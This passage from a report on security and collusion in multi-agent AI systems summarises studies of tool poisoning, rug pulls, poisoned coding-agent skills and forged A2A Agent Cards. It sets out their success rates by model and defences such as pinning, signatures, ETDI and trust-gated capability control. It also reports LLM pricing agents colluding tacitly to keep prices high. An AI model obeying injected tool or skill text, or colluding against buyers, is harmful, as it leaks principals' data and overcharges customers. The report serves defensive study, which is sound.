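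These rates could overstate or understate harm. They could overstate it because the researchers recorded the calls that models requested and did not check whether any damage followed. They could understate it because the researchers counted an attack as failed if the model called the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of failed attacks. The publisher would consider a call to a stranger's tool to be the use of an unauthorised capability.

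### Newer models under the same attack

The models in *MCPTox* date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, both newer and older, with the eleven frameworks and with OpenAI's programming interface alone for comparison. They connected each agent to one legitimate and one malicious server, planted a secret in its files, and gave it a harmless task. The tools actually ran, and a separate server recorded any request that reached the "attacker".

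Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs overall, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In most successful attacks, the agent sent a call containing the attacker's address or opened the secret file. The secret demonstrably reached the recording server in only 12.1% of successful attacks. That share is a minimum, because many of the other calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request without forwarding it.

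The lower average does not prove that models have improved since *MCPTox*, because the design of a test can matter as much as the age of the model. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 70.9% of the time there but only 3.6% here. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against each of Anthropic's three newest models in the study, compared with 12.5% for its older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, so a buyer cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

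Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 made the harmful call in only ten runs, but in four of them it had first described the text as a prompt injection.

The choice of framework usually made less difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. AG2, which seldom completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, had the lowest rate, at 4.6%. The model still requested those calls, so the same agent could be vulnerable if its developers connected the tools differently.

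### Tools that change after approval

Even a careful review covers only the version of a tool that the reviewer saw. A tool can behave well until people depend on it and then change, which security researchers call a rug pull. The operator may have planned the change from the start, or an attacker may have taken over the server later.

The operator can change the freight tool's description or the program behind it. If the operator rewrites the description, the harness receives the new text the next time it requests the list, and the publisher could compare it with the old one. If the operator changes only the program, the list stays the same. The tool might still return correct freight costs while keeping a copy of every order it receives. The publisher can't inspect the program directly when the MCP server runs on someone else's computer.

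Birhan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 56.3% of trials when a tool's behaviour changed after the agent had started relying on it, and in 76.3% when a server changed its set of tools after start-up. These figures measure how models responded after a change, not how often operators make such changes. They also depend partly on the language model that judged whether the attack had succeeded for 15 of the 25 attack types. When the researchers had a second model score the same trials, it disagreed on about one verdict in six.

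### Skills with harmful examples

A skill needs no server. Its instructions often include sample code or settings, which coding agents tend to copy into their work and run. An attacker can therefore hide something harmful in a sample without giving the agent any suspicious instruction.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, measured how often this works. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand a set of 81 expert-written skills to 1,070, covering 15 categories of attack such as stealing passwords or redirecting software downloads. They then asked coding agents to process a file with each skill. The agent could refuse, write the harmful code without running it, or write it and run it.

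| Agent and model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it | Runs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
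| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

Codex appears safest in the first column only because most of its runs crashed. It wrote or ran harmful code in about 30% of the runs that finished. Disguise also made a difference with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, where open instructions to perform a harmful step never worked but the hidden samples ran in 25 of 1,070 cases.

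The harness mattered much more here than in the tool-poisoning tests. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code about eleven times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code. OpenHands relied on the model's own caution, while Claude Code adds permission checks and restricts access to files. Sonnet 4.6's execution rate also rose, from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands, so the stricter harness apparently stopped some code that the model had been willing to write. Qu and colleagues conclude that such safeguards are nearly redundant for a well-trained model, because Sonnet refused only five skills in Claude Code that it ran in OpenHands, but their table supports a more cautious conclusion. The two products differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which safeguard was responsible for the lower rates in Claude Code.

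The study assumes that the agent has already found and loaded the malicious skill, but most agents would never encounter it in a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of skills. But other attacks may succeed more often once loaded. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites skill-based attacks that succeeded in 34% to 57% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, far above that model's execution rates in the table. The same review cites Skill-Inject, which had success rates of 7% to 17% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 57% to 83% against Google's Gemini models.

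An agent can also create a harmful skill itself. Some agents turn completed tasks into skills for later use. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this process to put harmful guidance into a skill that only the agent has written or edited. A check that covers only skills from outside would miss it.

### False Agent Cards

With A2A, an agent can extend its capabilities by finding another agent to do a task. If the purchasing agent reads a card that lists customs clearance, it can get goods cleared through customs, provided the card is true. A false card may exaggerate the remote agent's skills, imitate a known company or give an address that leads to someone else. The purchasing agent then sends its task and any accompanying documents to a party that the publisher did not choose.

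Agents' names can collide, just as tools' names can. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, A2A has no global rule to keep agents' names unique, and how well an agent's card is protected against tampering depends on how each organisation sets up its system. Signed cards help only if the caller checks the signature and knows which key to expect. ANP's decentralised identifiers, by contrast, are unique.

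Anbiaee and colleagues consider A2A less exposed than MCP when agents first join a system, because A2A's login methods limit what an impostor can reach. They judged this from the protocols' designs, not from recorded incidents, and their payment experiment did not cover A2A, so how often agents act on false cards is unknown.

### Tools written with AI

Reviewers also have more tools to check, and AI now helps write many of them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. Only about 4,900 of these tools existed in January 2025. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% that month to 62% in February 2026.

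Stein looked for traces of AI assistance in each project's records on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a coding agent credited as co-author, the agent's settings files, or changes submitted from its account. For the monthly trend, Stein counted only traces from a project's first month. The method misses developers who used AI without leaving a trace, so the true share is probably higher. It also counts a server as AI-assisted if it has a single trace, however small the AI's contribution, so the figures measure how common AI assistance is rather than how much of the code AI wrote.

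A tool written by an AI can still be authorised. The publisher's engineer could ask a coding agent for a freight calculator, then review and approve it like any other tool. The concern is that people can now produce tools, including ones with serious effects, faster than others can review them. Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

An agent that can write and run code may not need a published tool. It could write its own freight calculator halfway through an order, skipping tool discovery and any check that depends on it. Stein notes that monitoring public servers would stop being useful if agents commonly built tools as they needed them.

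### Who can notice a new capability?

In the single-organisation model, the publisher can inspect the whole path on its side and compare what each agent has loaded with what it approved. The usual software does not make this comparison, so somebody has to. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a server's tool list with the previous one. The comparison would not reveal a change to the program behind an outside tool, or a script that an agent wrote and ran with an approved coding tool. The publisher could discover these only from their effects, such as traffic to an unfamiliar address.

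The publisher also cannot count on its software suppliers to fix the weakness. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning to four vendors, who rejected all of them. But when Qu and colleagues reported specific flaws in coding agents, the vendors confirmed four and fixed two.

Reid and colleagues argue that controls move further beyond an organisation's reach as its agents deal with more outsiders, and so does the ability to notice a change. In the brokered model, the marketplace can see when a tool in its registry gets a new description. If members fetch their tool lists through the marketplace, it can also notice when a server shows them different descriptions, which no member could discover alone. The marketplace cannot see a skill that a mill's selling agent loads from elsewhere. The mill can, but it cannot see other members' traffic, and the publisher sees only the messages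 that the mill's agent sends.

In the decentralised model, each principal can check only its own agent. If the unknown paper seller's agent gains a tool that copies customers' orders, the agent's public description need not change, and the publisher may find out only when the orders turn up somewhere else. Another buyer who discovers that a freight server is malicious can publish a warning, but no one has to read it, and the operator can offer the same tool again under a new name.

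## How each model controls which capabilities are admitted

Noticing that an agent has a new capability helps only if somebody can stop the agent from using it. Admission controls determine which tools, skills and remote agents an agent may use, and can later withdraw permission.

The freight tool shows what each control can do. On day 0, an engineer at the publisher reads and approves the tool's description, which lists a parcel's weight and destination as inputs. On day 30, the operator of the MCP server rewrites the description to add the supplier's contract as an input. The purchasing agent can open contracts, so it might send one with every request.

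### Approval lists and provider names

The simplest control is an approval list, which names the tools an agent may load. The harness removes any other tool before the model reads it, including tools the agent finds halfway through a task. The list does not block the freight tool on day 30, because that tool is still approved.

A list of bare names is also easy to exploit, as the payment experiment showed. A provider-bound name pairs each tool with its server, so the list admits "quote" only from the freight company. MCP does not pair tools with providers, so the harness has to do it.

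The official MCP Registry, a public directory that opened as a preview in September 2025, offers something similar for servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that a server's name contains a web domain or GitHub account, and that only someone who proves control of that domain or account can publish under the name. This stops an impostor from using the freight company's exact name, but one who buys a domain that differs by one letter can still register a look-alike name, and the registry will verify it.

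Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must also not present a login credential issued by one authorisation server to another. If the freight server switches to a new authorisation server, the client has to register again, which gives the publisher a reason to ask why. But the operator can rewrite a tool without changing the login, and this does not trigger a new registration.

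### What a signature shows

A signed manifest is a file containing a tool's name, description and input format, along with the provider's signature. The signature shows that the text came from the provider and has not been altered since signing, but it does not show that the tool is safe. On day 30, the freight operator can sign the new description as easily as it signed the old one.

The July 2026 changes to MCP did not add signatures for tools, so developers who want them need an extension. A2A supports signed Agent Cards. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 0.3 of the protocol added the signature field, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check signatures. The card's owner converts the card to a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The owner then signs those bytes, and the client repeats the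 conversion and checks the signature.

Verifying a card's signature can stop an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address. However, a card can include a link to the keys that verify it, so a forger could sign a false card and link to their own keys. Ghumare therefore treats deciding whether to trust the organisation behind a key as a separate step from verifying the signature. The A2A specification makes signing optional and only recommends that clients verify signatures.

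Clients also need to check every card they use, wherever it came from. The agent framework AG2 can verify cards from a registry or a saved file, as well as cards it has just fetched. It accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, which lets an owner sign with both the old and new keys during a key change. But someone who has stolen the old key can also sign cards until clients stop trusting it.

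### Pinning and re-approval

To pin a tool, the harness stores a hash of the approved version and compares it with the hash of what the server sends later. If the two differ, the harness holds the tool back. This would catch the new description on day 30, and it works even if the provider signs nothing.

A pin can detect changes only to what was hashed. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 found that a pin covering only what the approval dialog had shown caught 1 of 8 test cases. The notes on each input field also reach the model, so the hash should include them. The hash can also cover a tool's program if the tool runs on the publisher's own computers, but for a remote tool it can cover only what the server sends. A pin also preserves any hidden instruction that the engineer missed on day 0.

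After a hash mismatch, somebody has to decide whether to approve the new version. Most changes are probably harmless. In an example from trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a developer updates a package from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, and each of the three descriptions the maintainer has reworded sets off an alarm. A hash cannot distinguish these edits from an attack. The blog recommends handling changes that coincide with a version update separately instead of ignoring them, which is sensible because an attacker can publish a new version too.

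### ETDI, a worked design

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, combine signing, pinning and re-approval in one extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. For the freight tool, it would work as follows:

1. The freight company creates a key pair. Clients get the public key with their software, from a key registry or through a certificate system.
2. The company signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.
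3. On day 0, the client verifies the signature and asks the user to approve the definition.
4. The client stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. When the client meets the tool again, it verifies the signature and compares the definition with the stored record.

The outcome on day 30 depends on who changed what.

| Change on day 30 | Signature | What the client does |
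|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters the description | Invalid | Rejects the tool |
| The operator signs a new description with a new version number | Valid | Asks the user to approve it |
| The operator signs a new description but keeps the old version number | Valid | Logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve it |
| Someone presents an older signed version with a known flaw | Valid | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on local policy |
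| The operator changes only the program | Valid | Loads the tool as usual |

In the second and third cases, security depends on a person reading the new text carefully. The last case is harder to solve. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the program to upload financial documents without changing the version number. They propose including in the signed definition a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of its interface. If the interface changes, so does the hash. But a program can start copying data without any change to its interface, and the provider writes the definition anyway.

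Bhatt and colleagues also use "tool poisoning" to mean a tool that impersonates a trusted one. Signatures work well against such impersonation, but they do not help against hidden instructions in a description that the provider has signed.

In a second variant of the design, an OAuth identity provider certifies each tool with a token tied to a particular version of that tool. Clients can then check for revocations in one place, but the identity provider becomes the trust root. Both variants assume that the user and the client software are trustworthy. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but they did not measure how many attacks it stops or how much delay it adds.

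### Limiting what an admitted tool can do

Unlike the checks so far, which concern what a tool claims to be, a sandbox limits what the tool can do. It runs the tool in an isolated environment with access only to certain files and network addresses. If the freight tool ran on the publisher's computers, a sandbox could keep it away from the contracts regardless of its description. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that a malicious tool could escape through an unpatched flaw in the sandbox, and that the programs hosting MCP clients often have wide access to a company's systems.

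A sandbox cannot control a program on someone else's server, or prevent the agent from sending that server a contract. To prevent such a transfer, the publisher needs a rule on outgoing calls, for instance that the freight tool may receive only a weight and a destination. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine for such rules. Before each call, it checks which tool is acting, the requested action, the data involved and the circumstances, then permits or denies the call. On day 30, the freight rule would block the contract even if a careless reviewer had approved the new description.

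They also suggest tracking which tools call which others, so that a low-privilege tool cannot trigger a more powerful one. This would miss some attacks made through tool descriptions. If the freight tool's description leads the model to make a payment, the model calls the payment tool directly, and the record shows no call between the two tools.

### Vetting and revocation through registries

A registry can vet tools before listing them, but the official MCP Registry does very little vetting. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but it does not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. It leaves security scanning to the sites that host the software and to downstream marketplaces. Those marketplaces are supposed to select from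 the registry's listings, so one that copies them all adds almost no protection.

Delisting is also a weak form of revocation. Model Context Protocol (2025) says that maintainers can block a harmful server and remove it from public access afterwards. In practice, the registry usually marks the entry "deleted" but leaves its details available, and each marketplace decides whether to drop it. Marketplaces are expected to fetch updates about once an hour. If the publisher's software also refreshes hourly, a removal could take up to two hours to reach it. Even then, the freight server keeps running, and any agent that has saved its address can still call it.

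To revoke a tool fully, the publisher therefore has to remove it from the approval list, cancel the tokens that give it access to company data, delete saved tool lists and, if someone has stolen the provider's key, stop trusting that key. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that old permissions can survive an update, so removing a tool's latest version may leave an earlier version's access in place.

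### Day 30 in the three models

In the single-organisation model, the publisher can send all its agents' MCP traffic through one gateway that holds the approval list and the pins. On day 30, the gateway finds the mismatch and blocks the tool for every agent. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier because web requests now name the requested tool in a header, which a gateway can read without unpacking the message. The trust root is the publisher's approval list and the administrators who can edit it. If an agent can reach the internet without going through the gateway, the gateway cannot check that traffic.

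The gateway may not detect a change immediately, because the server sets how long clients may keep a saved copy of its tool list. Clients can also ask to be notified when the list changes, but a dishonest operator has no reason to send the notice. While a saved copy is in use, the agent continues to read the approved description, though this offers no protection if the operator has also changed the program.

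In the brokered model, the marketplace can keep the pin for all its members. When it detects the new description, it delists the tool and blocks calls that pass through its gateway. Under the new MCP rules, a server's tool list should no longer vary between connections, so the marketplace can treat it as a warning sign if members with the same permissions receive different lists. The trust root is the marketplace's record of approved tools. Members rely on its reviewers to judge the change correctly, and the delisting does not protect a member that connects directly to the freight server.

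In the decentralised model, each client has to detect the change itself. The publisher's client can compare the description with the version it saved on day 0. This is called trust on first use. It makes the first version the trust root, so it reveals changes but cannot show that the first version was safe. If the client relies on a signature instead, the trust root is whatever links the key to the provider, such as the domain name system for a did:wba identifier. The signature check will still pass after the change, because the operator signed the new description. The publisher can block the tool for its own agents, but a client that never saved an earlier version will treat the new description as the original.

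### Comparing the protocols' risks

The four protocols that Anbiaee and colleagues compared in February 2026 differ in how much they help with these checks. Besides MCP, A2A and ANP, they covered Agora, a research protocol in which agents agree on how to communicate by sharing "protocol documents". They assessed twelve weaknesses, four for each stage of a protocol's life, and scored likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) from 1 to 3. The risk is then

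*R* = *L* × *I*

where 1 or 2 counts as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. The table summarises their conclusions.

| Protocol | When agents or tools join | During operation | During updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Among the most exposed, because identity checks are weak | High, because nothing enforces the integrity of tool code | High, because it does not require revocation, version pinning or signing |
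| Agora | Among the most exposed, because proof of identity is optional | High, because agents negotiate the rules as they go | High, because old or fake protocol documents can spread |
| A2A | In the middle, with login checks but no global registry | Moderate, because login checks limit misuse | Mostly local damage, though agents may accept old versions |
| ANP | Low to medium, thanks to cryptographic identities | Mixed, because an attack can spread between its layers | Relatively low, though outside components may escape its checks |

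These ratings are expert judgements based on the specifications rather than incident data, because the protocols had few public deployments. Small differences in judgement can change a rating. A weakness with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4, a medium risk, but raising the likelihood one step gives 6, a high risk.

Some of the reasons behind the ratings need updating. Anbiaee and colleagues describe Agent Cards as unsigned, but A2A already had an optional signature field, and version 1.0 has since made signatures easier to use consistently. Signatures lower the risk for clients that verify cards against a known key, but the original assessment still holds for all other clients.

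They also rate MCP poorly for names, because a public registry does not have to enforce unique ones. The official registry now checks who owns a server's name, but it does not check servers outside the registry or the names of individual tools. The new rules on credentials make it harder to misuse a login. None of the listed changes requires tools to be signed or pinned, so the high rating for MCP updates still seems justified.

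The ratings apply to protocols, not to deployment models. A company that uses MCP behind a strict gateway may be safer than one that uses ANP with unknown parties.

### Trust-Gated Capability Control

An approval list admits the same capabilities until somebody edits it. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) propose recalculating which capabilities to admit after every interaction. They are concerned that trusting an agent more makes it more useful but also increases the damage it can do if it is compromised.

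The method scores an agent on five layers: factual reliability, behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. Each layer has its own test, and the score is

*T* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* counts passes and *b* counts failures. Old results gradually lose weight, and each failure counts three times as much as a pass in their simulation. An agent that passes 90% of its tests thus settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. A low score on factual reliability also reduces the other layers' scores, and the overall score stays close to the weakest layer.

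The controller grants capability *c* only if

overall score ≥ θ(*c*), and score on layer *l* ≥ θ(*c*, *l*) for every layer *l* that *c* requires

where θ is a threshold that the deployer sets. The publisher might let an agent search for paper at a score of 0.3 but require 0.7 for payments. If the score later falls below the threshold, the controller withdraws the capability.

Nipu and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a single agent, without a language model. After 80 reliable steps, the agent's factual reliability dropped from about 90% to 30%, but it still passed 93% of its behaviour tests. With a threshold of 0.55, the controller withdrew the capability after an average of 3.1 interactions across 400 runs. A controller that used only the behaviour tests would not have withdrawn it.

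The controller may respond quickly at the risk of restricting honest agents. At these settings, the factual reliability score alone would take about ten interactions to fall from 0.75 to 0.55, but the controller acted after about three. This suggests that the agent's overall score was already close to the threshold while it was honest. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often honest agents lost a capability by mistake.

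As with ratings, an agent can earn a high score and then abuse it. If the unknown paper seller qualifies for £5,000 orders and then starts cheating, and the controller takes three orders to react, the publisher loses £15,000. The publisher therefore still needs a spending limit. A patient cheat could do better by failing only one factual test in twenty. Its score on that layer would settle at 0.95 / (0.95 + 3 × 0.05), or about 0.86, and it would keep the capability indefinitely if it did well on the other layers.

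All of this assumes each test gives useful evidence about its layer. The publisher can test its own agents and read their logs. A marketplace can test its members' agents from outside and check their messages, but it may not be able to see how they reached an answer. On the open web, the publisher has little evidence beyond what a seller delivers.

### Who pays for strict admission?

Strict admission takes time and makes agents less flexible. If the publisher uses 200 tools, each changes once a month and a review takes 15 minutes, its engineers spend 50 hours a month on reviews. Until the freight tool is approved, the purchasing agent may have to wait or finish an order without it. Reviewers with a long queue are also more likely to approve changes without reading them properly.

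Delays can also reduce security. If the day-30 change were a repair, holding it back would leave the publisher with the flawed version. Anbiaee and colleagues write that attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw until a fix is installed. The publisher could review urgent fixes faster, but attackers would then have a reason to label their changes as urgent.

Under ETDI, tool developers would have to protect signing keys, publish a new version for every change to a definition and declare permissions in detail. Makers of client software would have to build the checks and explain them to users. Bhatt and colleagues note that the benefits depend on wide adoption. Until then, a client that rejects unsigned tools loses access to many harmless ones, while a client that only displays a warning relies on users to heed it.

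A broker can review each tool once for all its members. If 300 marketplace members used the same 200 tools, separate reviews would take them 15,000 hours a month, compared with 50 hours for one shared review of each tool. But every member has to wait in the marketplace's review queue and accept its judgement, even if a tool that is safe for one member gives another's agent access to sensitive data. On the open web, each client must review tools itself or use them unreviewed. New developers are likely to suffer most, because a busy reviewer will often choose a familiar company's tool over an unknown one that may be just as safe.

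## How collusion between agents arises

Approval lists and spending limits control what a single agent may do. Agents can collude without breaking any of these rules, because collusion can consist of actions their principals have usually approved, such as setting a price or placing a bid.

### Forms of collusion and who pays for them

Suppose two mills sell the same grade of paper through the marketplace, each with its own selling agent. The agents could collude explicitly, by agreeing on a price in their messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate used the opportunity to collude. The agents could also collude tacitly, if each matched the other's every price cut until both stopped cutting, or covertly, through signals that look like ordinary business.

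Different forms of collusion also harm different victims. If the mills' agents keep prices high, the publisher and other customers pay more and the mills gain. Reid and colleagues point out that the organisation running a colluding agent typically benefits, unlike in most of the failures they study, so it has little reason to look for the problem. If the two agents take turns undercutting a third mill until it leaves the marketplace, that mill is harmed first, and customers may even pay less for a while. If the publisher's own agents split orders to stay under the approval limit, they harm the publisher.

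Collusion can also harm a buyer through the buyer's own agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers independently adopt complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. For instance, if the publisher's purchasing agent tends to pick whatever appears first, the marketplace could sell the top position and the mill that bought it could raise its price, without the two agreeing to exploit the publisher.

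### When collusion pays

Economists explain tacit collusion as a repeated game. Suppose the two mills each set a price every week, and the purchasing agent sends most of its order to the cheaper one. Three weekly profits matter, here in hundreds of pounds:

- The collusive profit is what each mill earns while both keep the price high. It is 15.
- The deviation profit is what a mill earns in a week when it undercuts and the other's price is still high. It is 22.
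- The competitive profit is what each earns when both compete on price. It is 10.

In any single week, a mill earns more by undercutting (22) than by keeping its price high (15). But the mills set prices repeatedly. Suppose each agent keeps its price high as long as the other does, and competes on price permanently after any cut. A mill that undercuts then earns 22 for one week and 10 a week after that.

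To compare the two choices, the mill has to weigh later profits against present ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a pound of next week's profit is worth today. It is below 1 partly because people prefer money sooner, and partly because the rivalry may end before next week. Keeping the price high is worth

15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

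Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good when 15 ≥ 22(1 − δ) + 10δ, or 12δ ≥ 7. Collusion therefore holds if δ is at least 7/12, about 0.58. The general condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The numerator is what the cheat gains in the first week, here 7. The denominator is that gain plus what the cheat loses in each later week, here 5. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain when cheating brings in little and the price war that follows costs the cheat a lot.

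If there is only an even chance that the mills will still be competing next week, δ is at most 0.5 and the mills cannot sustain the high price. The threshold also depends on the buyer. If the purchasing agent moved its whole order at the slightest price difference, undercutting would earn 30 instead of 22 and the threshold would rise to 15/20, or 0.75.

Slow reactions also make collusion harder. If the other mill needs two weeks to respond to a price cut, the cheat earns 22 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 7/12, or δ of at least about 0.76. A selling agent that checks prices every minute leaves a cheat almost no time to profit, which is the main reason economists worry about fast pricing software.

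Meeting the condition makes collusion sustainable but does not guarantee that it will start. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that repeated-game theory identifies the outcomes sellers can sustain but does not predict which one they will reach. Two patient mills could instead compete from the first week onwards.

### German petrol stations

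The best evidence from a real market concerns software that did not use language models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German rules require stations to disclose their prices, so the software could follow the prices of every local rival.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to shocks in the crude oil price and the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

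Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations anyway, for example because managers bought it when they expected better business. To separate the software's effect from such differences, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters supported adoption. A decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

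Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), which summarises the journal version they co-wrote, puts the average rise in margins at roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted algorithmic pricing than where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same colleagues reported 9% overall and 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted, and Reid and colleagues quote roughly 36%.

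The pattern of margin increases is more informative than their size. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, or in two- and three-station markets where only some stations had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. Once every station in a market had adopted it, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Such quick punishment makes undercutting unprofitable in the repeated game.

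The researchers never saw the software's code and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If the stations did, the supplier could have acted as a hub that coordinated its customers, which is different from independent programs adapting to one another. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

### Language models as sellers

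Fish and colleagues tested whether language models also keep prices high. In their simulated market, two firms sold similar products for 300 periods, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price. The agents could not message each other. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price cuts. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

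The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated the profit goal, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 periods when the instructions included the remark about selling more, but were clearly higher without it and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

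To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set prices 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons need not match what produced its answer. The agents also punished price cuts, but far more mildly than with the permanent price war in the two-mill example. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a cut of 0.10 by one firm was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period.

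Another result fits the theory poorly. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones amounts to lowering δ, which should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at about 1.69. The agents evidently did not weigh present and future profits as the formula assumes, so the formula describes the sellers' incentives better than the models' behaviour.

Fish and colleagues found the effect again when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. With the instructions that had produced the highest prices, the average price was 1.79 and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They had also found a similar effect in auctions with GPT-4, at the seller's expense. Bidders whose instructions noted that lower winning bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for bidders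 whose instructions noted that higher bids win more often.

### Different models, different outcomes

In these experiments, both firms used the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up a market of four firms and tested inexpensive models from four companies, both alone and in combination, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each line-up. The agents again could not communicate. Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible gain that the firms captured:

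Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When one model ran all four firms, Δ was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. High prices alone do not prove successful collusion. GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level, so customers paid more but the firms captured none of the gain.

Every model faced the same incentives. A firm that undercut the monopoly price earned 0.34 instead of 0.20, and the competitive profit was 0.08. With these figures, the repeated-game condition gives a threshold of (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. The four models still produced four different markets, so the condition predicts little by itself.

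Mixing models did not reliably help customers. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, and those that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Having two GPT firms was enough to prevent any market from settling.

Gemini charged the highest prices throughout, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms that priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others profit by staying just below it. The mutual threat in the two-mill example matters much less here.

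How a company connects the model to the market can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale. In the first, each agent saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Prices stayed high when both sellers used this set-up. In the second, each agent saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 periods. Prices fell almost to cost when both sellers used this one.

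In a related market with differentiated products, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full history with a summary changed prices the most. They ran each variation five times and the runs differed widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two simulated firms, run by GPT models, could each sell two goods. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the market for the good that the other could make more cheaply. If the two mills did this with book paper and card, the publisher would have only one seller for each.

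### The dispute over simulated markets

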